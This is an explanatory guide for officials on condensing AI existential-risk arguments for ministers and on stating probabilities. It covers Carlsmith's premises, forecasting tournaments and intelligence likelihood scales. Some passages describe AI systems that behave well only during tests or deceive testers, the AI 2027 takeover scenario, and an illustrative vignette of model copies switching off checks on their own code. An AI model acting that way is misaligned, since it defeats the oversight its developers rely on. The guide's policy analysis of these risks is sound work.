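A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the ordinary average, because it gives full weight to the possibility that the 81% case is the real one. In Bates's simulations, the ordinary average was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

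The random mixing is also questionable, as Bates accepts. Someone who worries about one step may well worry about the next, and mixing separates that person's answers. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the headline figure rose to about 2.3% and the ordinary average to about 17.3%.

Bates's more useful result is that a middling average can conceal many low-risk possibilities and a few terrible ones. If it does, it would be worth paying to find out which of them we face. The 5%, the 1.6% and the 18.7% have different deadlines, assumptions and averaging methods, and a sentence in a brief that quotes any one figure alone will leave out this information.

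### Do long chains mislead?

Yudkowsky calls one common fault in such arguments the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call anything almost certain. Someone who never gives any step a probability above 90% can give a six-step argument at most 53%, and the same argument in twelve steps at most 28%, so an author can lower the estimated risk by describing it in more detail. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound, and gives the example of somebody who builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

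He checked for the effect by rewriting the argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That is weak evidence, because he already knew the six-premise result, and he doesn't claim much for it. His better reply is that a short version has the opposite fault. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, a single overall estimate makes it easy to forget some of them.

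Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, later assessed the same premises. Carlsmith reported that they gave the last three probabilities of 25%, 5% and 40%. Those multiply to 0.5%, and including the first three can't raise the product, yet the group put the whole argument at 1%. A group's estimates for the premises don't have to multiply exactly to its overall estimate, but here the overall estimate is higher than the product, as Yudkowsky would predict.

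The framing can matter as much as the number of steps. A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed very high. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. On Carlsmith's list, a catastrophe happens only if everything goes wrong. Lifland would rather ask how we could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that takes, say, three successes with a probability of 80% each, the chance of getting there is only 51%, and each added step lowers the estimated chance of safety rather than of catastrophe.

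Long chains can also hide assumptions that several premises share. Carlsmith's fourth figure should be the probability you'd give his fourth premise after learning that the third is true. If safe systems are much harder to build than systems that look safe, the likely reason is that developers understand their systems poorly, which also makes serious failures more likely. People find it difficult to imagine that a premise is true and may give the figure they'd have given anyway. If that figure is 40% and the right one is 80%, multiplying it by 40% for another step gives 16% instead of 32%.

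A shared assumption can just as easily push the total up. All six figures come from Carlsmith, who says the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it. If talking to them has made him too worried, it has probably affected all six figures. He tried to allow for this, but admits he did so hazily.

These are good reasons to distrust the product, but much weaker reasons to distrust the list of premises, which is what someone needs to shorten the argument.

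### Inferential distance

Inferential distance depends on the reader as well as the argument. Carlsmith's conclusion might be two steps away for an official who tests AI models and ten for one who works on farm subsidies. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people who fail to explain something have usually gone back one step when they needed to go back two or more.

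García Martínez of ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. If she just said that AI poses an extinction risk, she could expect them to ask "How so?"

Even the most thorough forum writers can only write down the steps they know about. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against anyone. Neither belief appears among Carlsmith's premises, and either could stop a reader from accepting his third premise. A listener may say only "that won't happen" without stating the belief behind it, so García Martínez recommends asking questions until they do.

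For a brief, this means finding out which premises the reader already accepts before deciding what to cut. Someone who accepts four premises doesn't need an argument for them, and reading one will leave them with less patience for the fifth.

### Making the cut

Suppose a minister has to decide whether to consult on a legal duty for AI developers to admit outside testers. An official wants to use Carlsmith's argument and begins by summarising it in order:

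> By 2070, people will probably be able to build AI systems that can plan, act and gain power, and will have strong reasons to build them. Safe systems may be much harder to build than systems that only look safe. If companies deploy systems that only look safe, those systems could cause over a trillion dollars of damage. The harm could grow until humanity loses control for good, which would be an existential catastrophe.

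This summary is fair to Carlsmith but no use to the minister. It opens with two things the minister probably believes already, buries the important sentence in the middle, and never mentions testing.

The official can start by cutting the premises the minister already accepts. Companies are openly trying to build very capable AI systems, so a minister who is considering regulating them won't need the first two. The sixth can go too, at least in Britain. García Martínez quotes a 2025 speech in which Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called losing control of advanced AI catastrophic. The official would have to argue about whether a permanent loss of human power counts as "existential" only if someone at the briefing thought the loss might turn out well.

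That leaves the third, fourth and fifth premises. The official can find the one that matters for this decision by supposing each in turn is false and checking whether the recommendation still holds.

If the fifth premise is false, AI systems might still do a trillion dollars of damage before people regain control. Carlsmith compares that to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and outside testing would be well worth having if it could prevent even one. If the fourth is false, the damage is smaller, but avoiding it could still justify a £2 million consultation. If the third is false, though, developers can build safe systems without much extra difficulty, or can at least see which of their systems are unsafe, so they would have little need of outside testers. The brief should therefore focus on the third premise, particularly the part about systems that look safe but aren't.

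A forum post might well concentrate on the fifth premise instead. Of the last three, it contributes most to the superforecasters' total being lower than Carlsmith's, because their 5% is an eighth of his 40%. The choice of premise also depends on the decision. The fifth would matter far more for an international treaty to halt the development of advanced AI, because few governments would accept a halt to prevent damage that they could later repair.

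Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40%. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance, unless a system was actively deceiving its testers. The brief therefore can't state as a fact that developers will miss something. With that limit, and with the recommendation to consult already at the top of the page, the official might write:

> AI developers could release a system that passes their safety tests and then acts against their instructions. Developers train these systems rather than writing them line by line, so they have to infer a system's goals from its behaviour, and a system may behave well only during tests. The damage could be severe, and if companies have given such systems enough control, people may be unable to take it back. Outside testers wouldn't catch every fault, but they have less reason than the developer to stop looking for them.

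That is 93 words. The third premise comes first, followed by the reason to believe it. The fourth and fifth share a sentence, and the last sentence connects the danger to the decision. The cut removes the date, all the probabilities and any indication of whether "could" means one chance in three or one in a thousand. Whether a probability of catastrophe should reach a minister at all is a separate question, but the official should know that this information is gone.

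The annex can hold the six premises, Carlsmith's figures with their date, his later revision and the main objections. Colleagues who check it will want claims they can compare with evidence, and "safe systems are much harder to build" is too broad. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims. One is that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from use. Researchers can test current models for this ability, which is also directly relevant to the sentence about systems that behave well only under test.

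A bad cut might look like this:

> Leading researchers believe that advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity. We recommend consulting on independent testing.

The shorter version keeps Carlsmith's conclusion. But the minister will ask how that could happen, or why the company wouldn't notice, and the official will have to look in the annex. Anyone who has read the longer version can reply that the company might see only passed tests. That also answers the parliamentarian who trusted the board, since the board would see the same results.

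An official can test the brief before sending it by giving it to a colleague who hasn't read the original argument and asking the first question a sceptical minister would ask. The colleague should be able to answer in their own words. García Martínez found that parliamentarians also wanted to be able to do this, because constituents and colleagues would ask why they had taken a position.

### Telling it as a story

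A long argument can also reach a politician as a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month account of how superhuman AI might arrive. In it, an American company uses AI to speed up its own research, China steals its model, and by late 2027 there are signs that the AI is working against its developers. A committee then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down just enough to regain control.

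Its best-known reader is JD Vance, the US vice-president, who told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it. When asked about a pause in AI development, he said he didn't know, and worried that China might not stop. Forum users then argued over how well the scenario had worked. Some thought it had failed because he was still thinking about a race with China, while others thought it had done remarkably well because he hadn't dismissed a pause.

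Lifland, who co-wrote it, explained the choice of form in an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026). He thinks a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. A scenario also answers "How so?" on every page. Writing one can expose gaps in the writers' thinking. For example, Lifland and his co-writers tried for some time to write an ending in which the world had more than a few months to make AI safe, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

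As a forecast, however, a scenario depends on hundreds of steps. Ten independent details, each with a 50% chance, have about a 0.1% chance of all coming true. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI ends up with, and he thinks it less likely than not that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. He and his co-authors tried to get the large points right and filled in the rest because a story needs details.

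They couldn't solve this by always choosing the likeliest event. Lifland gives the example of something very strange that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who follows the odds will leave it out every time, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67%. A story that includes only the likeliest event each month can therefore be unlikely as a whole, mainly because too few strange things happen in it.

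Many readers of *AI 2027* took away mainly the year in its title. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians (the dates by which they put the probability at 50%) were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2028 before publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander said they had kept 2027 partly because it would be annoying to change, and suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. But the title had already reduced the argument to a date, which was the part that kept changing.

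By the time of the AXRP interview, Kokotajlo had moved his median for human-level AI later, from 2028 to about 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

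The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, its chance had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

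A brief from April 2025 would have needed very little correction if it had relied on the argument that AI can speed up AI research and so leave less time for checks. Had it relied on the predicted year instead, it would have looked alarmist for much of the time since, and then too relaxed about a speed-up that came early.

A brief can use the same method on a much smaller scale. For the decision about outside testers, the official might add a few lines, marked as an illustration:

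> A developer tests a new model for three weeks and finds nothing wrong. The developer then sets thousands of copies to work on the next model. In October, an engineer notices that the copies have been switching off the checks on their own code, but a bank is already using the next model to approve payments.

These particular events are unlikely, and without the label the minister may first ask about the bank. But a minister who remembers the story can explain to Parliament why a developer's clean test results might not be enough.

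## Deciding whether to give a probability of catastrophe

The 93-word version of Carlsmith's argument contains no probabilities, so a minister who reads it may well ask how likely a catastrophe is. The official could reply with Carlsmith's original 5%, his later figure of more than 10%, or the superforecasters' 1%. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on any such figure.

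### The case against a number

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government wants to ban open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies and researchers who use these models would lose a lot, and the government would have to give them a reason. If the reason is a 10% chance of extinction, officials must be able to explain the 10%, and they can only get that explanation from whoever made the forecast.

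Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic: use past cases, deduce the probability from a theory, or point to a record of accurate forecasts. They argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Anyone who estimates a probability from past cases needs a reference class, the set of cases used to estimate how often something happens. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers in the same city, and a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution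 and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even thousands of past cases may not be enough for a reliable probability. The death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks follow a regular pattern. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends that pattern to an attack that kills everyone and gets a probability of about 3 in a billion over 50 years. But the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a slight departure from it at higher death tolls could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

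Because asteroid impacts are a purely physical process, astronomers can use theory and the thousands of small impacts they have observed to calculate how often a huge one should occur. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a human-level system needs about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier, and even if it's right, it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

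Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. This helps someone writing a brief, because parts of an argument can have closer precedents than the whole. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, but researchers can count how often a model behaves differently when it detects a test. A brief can report that frequency without giving a probability of extinction.

### The 2022 tournament and its successors

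Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds.

In the forecasting tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others. The paper finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants weighed the evidence as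 good Bayesians would. It notes that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where they might soon have been proved wrong.

The form of the question can matter more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for their estimate in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. As titotal points out, at least one of these answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The effect might be smaller for experts than for these members of the public, but the result should worry anyone who wants to quote a survey.

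Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 tournament questions (out of 172) whose answers had become known. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. An official therefore can't choose between 3% and 0.38% by asking who has the better record in the tournament.

The results are also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that superforecasters' estimates deserved some trust if anyone's did. Across all the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields did about as well as superforecasters. On four AI benchmarks, both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more so. They gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. They had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the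 International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 at 2.3%. But four benchmarks are a small sample, and one general error about AI progress could explain all four underestimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest comparable forecasts. They come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI experts repeatedly since 2025. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's estimates under slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

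| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are not comparable with the 3% from 2022, which was for extinction. The tournament had a separate question about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of people. Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the institute, reports medians of 12% for experts and 2.1% for superforecasters by 2100. Even this comparison doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups contain different people and the 2026 figures assume a particular speed of progress. The panel answered before METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, so there is now more reason for a brief to quote the second row.

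### Two forecasters and a hundred million questions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you could not spot a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks, even with a very long record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

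The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are negative, and higher is better. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of scoring higher than G.

In their example, F and G answer different questions, and the result depends heavily on this. To see why, start with how much better F is. The two differ only when the true probability *p* is below 1%, and on such a question F's expected lead is:

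*p* ln(*p* / 0.01) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / 0.99)

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, the lead is about 0.01² / 4, or 0.000025 per question.

When they answer different questions, luck swamps this tiny lead. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.5, since even a perfect forecaster is sometimes surprised. For F to have a 95% chance of winning, the expected lead must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores. The number of questions each must answer is then:

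*N* = 1.645² × (0.5² + 0.5²) / 0.000025² ≈ 2.2 billion

Narayanan and Kapoor get a smaller number because they estimate only the order of magnitude, as 1 / 0.01⁴, and leave out the constants.

Now give both forecasters the same questions. They get identical scores whenever the true probability is at least 1%, so most of the luck cancels. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is only about 0.01 / 2, or 0.005 per question, and the calculation becomes:

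*N* = 1.645² × 0.005² / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

The estimate of 108,000 questions is slightly too low because the formula assumes that the total difference follows a bell curve. Only about 1,080 of those questions have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those 1,080 events happen. Calculating the chances directly for such small numbers raises the estimate to about 136,000. Narayanan and Kapoor say F would need about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, but using shared questions reduces that to roughly 100,000.

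In most tournaments, everyone answers the same questions. Organisers who asked only about events with true probabilities below 1% would need about 1,400 questions to detect the exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call it undetectable. But the 2022 tournament had 172 questions on all subjects, so they are right about any record that an official is likely to see.

A longer forecasting record would not answer their better objection, that AI catastrophe has no reference class. Someone who has forecast rare floods and coups very well might still have no special insight into AI.

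They also suspect that scoring rules encourage forecasters to give high probabilities, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. But the rule rewards people for reporting their average. Someone who thinks there's a one in ten chance that the risk is 10%, and a nine in ten chance that it's close to zero, should report about 1%. A government needs this average, as it does with Bates's simulations, even though it may look inflated beside a median near zero.

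### Replies

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these particular probabilities, but they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. The podcast Doom Debates missed this distinction in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode that accused their essay of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

Molly Hickman, who analysed data for the tournament and later worked at Metaculus, has defended the use of forecasts in policy. Her best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the winter of 2021–22, one magazine called an invasion unlikely, President Biden called it a "distinct possibility", and another outlet ruled it out. The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. An official who followed the forecast could see how fast the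 danger was growing, which was hard to tell from the articles.

An invasion within a year is much easier to forecast than extinction within a century, because there are past invasions to compare it with and everyone finds out who was right. But Hickman doesn't think the exact spread of extinction forecasts matters much to policymakers. She thinks they should use forecasting to identify the events that would come before a catastrophe, and to agree on how worried each event should make them.

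Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and a worried person who puts it at 10%. In her example, an AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The worried person had given this an 80% chance and moves only to 10.2%. The sceptic had given it a 1% chance and moves to one in a thousand. The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand implies a starting risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure. The highest the sceptic could consistently go is one in 10,000. Still, readers can find the mistake only because Hickman wrote the numbers down, which is a good argument for doing so.

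Real sceptics and worriers tried this in the institute's 2023 search for cruxes, which Ezra Karger, its research director, described in an interview with 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Eleven people put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and 11 put it at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly changed their estimates. The best question they could expect to settle by 2030 would, on average, close the gap by only about one percentage point.

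However, they disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or another severe harm, such as a major fall in population. Telling a minister that the two groups mostly disagree about timing is more useful than giving either group's figure for 2100, though that conclusion rests on the opinions of 22 people.

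Another reply is that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader asked in the comments how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom, so they look for reasons why forecasts might be too high and leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low.

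That rule is reasonable for a ban but much weaker as an argument against paying for research, which restricts nobody. A duty to admit outside testers falls somewhere in between. How far an official should accept Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on how much the proposal would restrict people.

Karger also argues that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. In congressional hearings about AI, he says, speakers assume that the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say how big they think it is. For example, a hypothetical testing scheme that cost £50 million a year and halved the chance of a £10 billion accident would pay for itself if the accident had more than a 1% chance of happening each year without the scheme. A minister who rejects the scheme as poor value is acting as if the chance is below 1%, whether or not anyone has said so.

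Narayanan and Kapoor don't entirely avoid giving a probability either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

Their principle about justification is a partial answer to Karger. A minister can reject a restriction because there is no reason for it that the public would accept, without having a view on whether the risk is above or below 1%. But the principle doesn't help with ordinary spending, where officials have to compare one danger with another.

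Neither side fully deals with the fact that a probability of catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent one, as another reader of the essay observed. A forecaster might say 1% because they expect governments to act, and a minister might then take that figure as a reason not to act. The minister needs to know how much each option would change the risk. LEAP's separate figures for slow and rapid progress come a little closer to showing this, but a minister cannot simply choose slow progress.

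### Later writing on both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their argument in a longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They added that the effects of policies are also uncertain, "not just in magnitude but also in direction". This partly answers the complaint that uncertainty can support either side, though it also applies to their own claim that limiting access to powerful AI would make catastrophe more likely. They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions about AI are wrong.

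The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputed, among other things, that AI will spread slowly and that policymakers can set some risks apart as "speculative". Later that year, people from both camps wrote a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and others, 2025). They still disagreed about the long run, but found that they largely agreed on what to expect in the next few years and on policy priorities. A brief about the next step may therefore not need a probability of catastrophe, since people who disagree widely about that probability can still agree on what to do next.

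Narayanan and Kapoor always accepted forecasts of less extreme events, and Narayanan co-authored LEAP's first paper (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), which reports a survey of 339 experts on topics such as AI's share of US electricity use. By May 2026, he and Kapoor had written another essay, on the downsides of extraordinary government intervention. A notice from the Berkman Klein Center, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), quotes them as saying that getting policy right is "hard, but important".

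Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events. Karger told 80,000 Hours that nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that a policymaker can't easily rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online. Some effective altruists share these doubts. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* says that its writer usually believes the average forecast, but couldn't find a combined forecast of existential risk that looked reliable.

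The panel offers officials more than a single survey can, because the Forecasting Research Institute can ask the same people again. It first did so in spring 2026, with a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But the panel's figures need careful reading. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch announcement for the panel, originally reported 23% as the probability of an outcome, when the experts had been predicting how other panellists would answer. The institute corrected the text after readers noticed.

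### A number, a range or neither

An official should give a single number when the event is clearly defined, someone can explain where the number came from, and a different number could change the recommendation. "The model misbehaved in 40 of 2,000 trials" easily meets these conditions. So does a break-even figure, such as the 1% for the imaginary testing scheme, because the department's economists can check the costs and benefits behind it. The official can then ask whether the minister thinks the risk is above or below that figure, which is easier to answer than "how likely is it?"

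Forecasts of smaller disasters are a borderline case. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. Both figures are still judgements, but the two groups roughly agree, the event is defined, and people will eventually find out whether it happened. A brief could quote both figures, with the date of the survey.

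For extinction or a global catastrophe, the official should give a range if the minister asks how likely it is, or if nobody could defend the recommendation without some idea of the answer. A treaty to halt AI development is such a case. It would cost a great deal and restrict many people, so the minister has to know how far apart informed people are:

> Informed people disagree widely about this risk. In a 2022 study, half of the AI experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% or more, while half of a group with strong forecasting records put it at 0.4% or less. No one can reliably tell who is right.

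The official shouldn't average the two figures, because the average would hide the disagreement and nobody could explain where the new figure came from. If the treaty is worth signing at 3% but not at 0.4%, the official should say so in the submission, because the minister is then deciding which group to believe.

The official should leave the number out of the submission when the recommendation would be the same at either end of the range. The consultation on outside testers is one such case, because it restricts nobody yet and would be worth running even if AI caused only smaller accidents. Adding "3%" would invite an argument about extinction that the minister doesn't need to settle by 14 March. One person's p(doom) should stay out too, however eminent the person, unless the official can explain what that person meant by doom, what date the estimate runs to, and why they chose that figure.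 The range can still go in the official's own notes for the meeting, because the minister may ask for it.

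## Wording likelihood and confidence

An official who leaves the number out of a submission may still have to choose a word such as "unlikely". British and American intelligence analysts tie such words to ranges of probability, partly because of a misunderstanding in 1951. The words can therefore be less vague than they look beside a forum writer's percentages.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped agree the wording, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent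 then asked the colleagues who had approved the estimate with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to settle what such phrases meant. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the odds instead and used only five levels: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). The margins ranged from 5 to 12 percentage points either way.

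Kent reserved "possible" for something important that is neither certain nor impossible, and whose odds nobody can estimate. An analyst who used the word this way would be telling readers to make contingency plans. Kent didn't allow modifiers, which ruled out "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy could follow Kent's rule and call extinction "possible" without giving odds.

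Kent knew that readers might not accept this. When analysts said they couldn't estimate something, their customers asked what they were paid for. Sometimes the analysts gave in, and once they overprinted their tables with a red warning not to use them without the caveats.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", opposed him. They thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully he chose the word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He never got the agencies to adopt his table.

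### The British and American scales

Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a common scale for expressing likelihood in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story, and analysts across government now use an updated version called the probability yardstick. The current yardstick is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015).

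| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55–75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
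| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British scale has gaps between its bands, so no term clearly covers 7%, while the American bands share their edges, so 20% falls under two terms. The term most likely to mislead an outsider is "realistic possibility". A campaigner might use it to mean only that a danger could really happen, but a British analyst would take it to mean a probability of at least 40%.

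These scales are for intelligence analysts, and officials don't have to use them in ordinary submissions. But a minister who reads intelligence assessments will have seen the terms. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* require analysts to explain any other wording they use for probability, which is a good rule for officials too.

The UK government says it prefers words to percentages because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look more precise than it is. The US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, but by 2015 it was telling analysts that it did not condone them.

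Leaders still hear numerical probabilities. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) recounts that before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". On today's British scale, 60% is "likely" and 40% is a "realistic possibility".

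Directive 203 also overlaps a good deal with LessWrong's habits. Analysts should state any assumption that an argument depends on, name the developments that would change their judgement, and explain how that judgement differs from their last one. ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A rationalist who has written down cruxes and updates has already done much of this work.

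### Confidence is a separate judgement

Analysts also have to say how good the basis for a probability is, which they call analytic confidence. In Britain they rate it high, moderate or low, depending on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then explain what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where they can, what would reduce it.

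Likelihood and confidence need separate ratings because new evidence can change one estimate much more than another that started at the same probability. Suppose one AI model misbehaved in 20 of 200 safety tests and another in 1 of 10. An analyst with no other information might give each a 10% chance of misbehaving in the next test. If each model then misbehaves in four of ten more tests, the first model's total becomes 24 of 210, or 11%, and the second's becomes 5 of 20, or 25%. A minister who knows that confidence is low can expect the probability to change, and may decide to pay for more tests before acting.

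American intelligence agencies have had particular reason to word likelihood and confidence carefully since their mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 law requires them to express uncertainty or confidence properly, and Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Combining the two can mislead, because someone who hears "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack".

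Likelihood and confidence aren't completely separate. A research paper from the National Intelligence University reports that the same factors matter for both judgements. Thin evidence for an attack, for example, is a reason for low confidence and for giving the attack a lower probability. The paper also reports that agencies define confidence differently, which confuses analysts and their readers.

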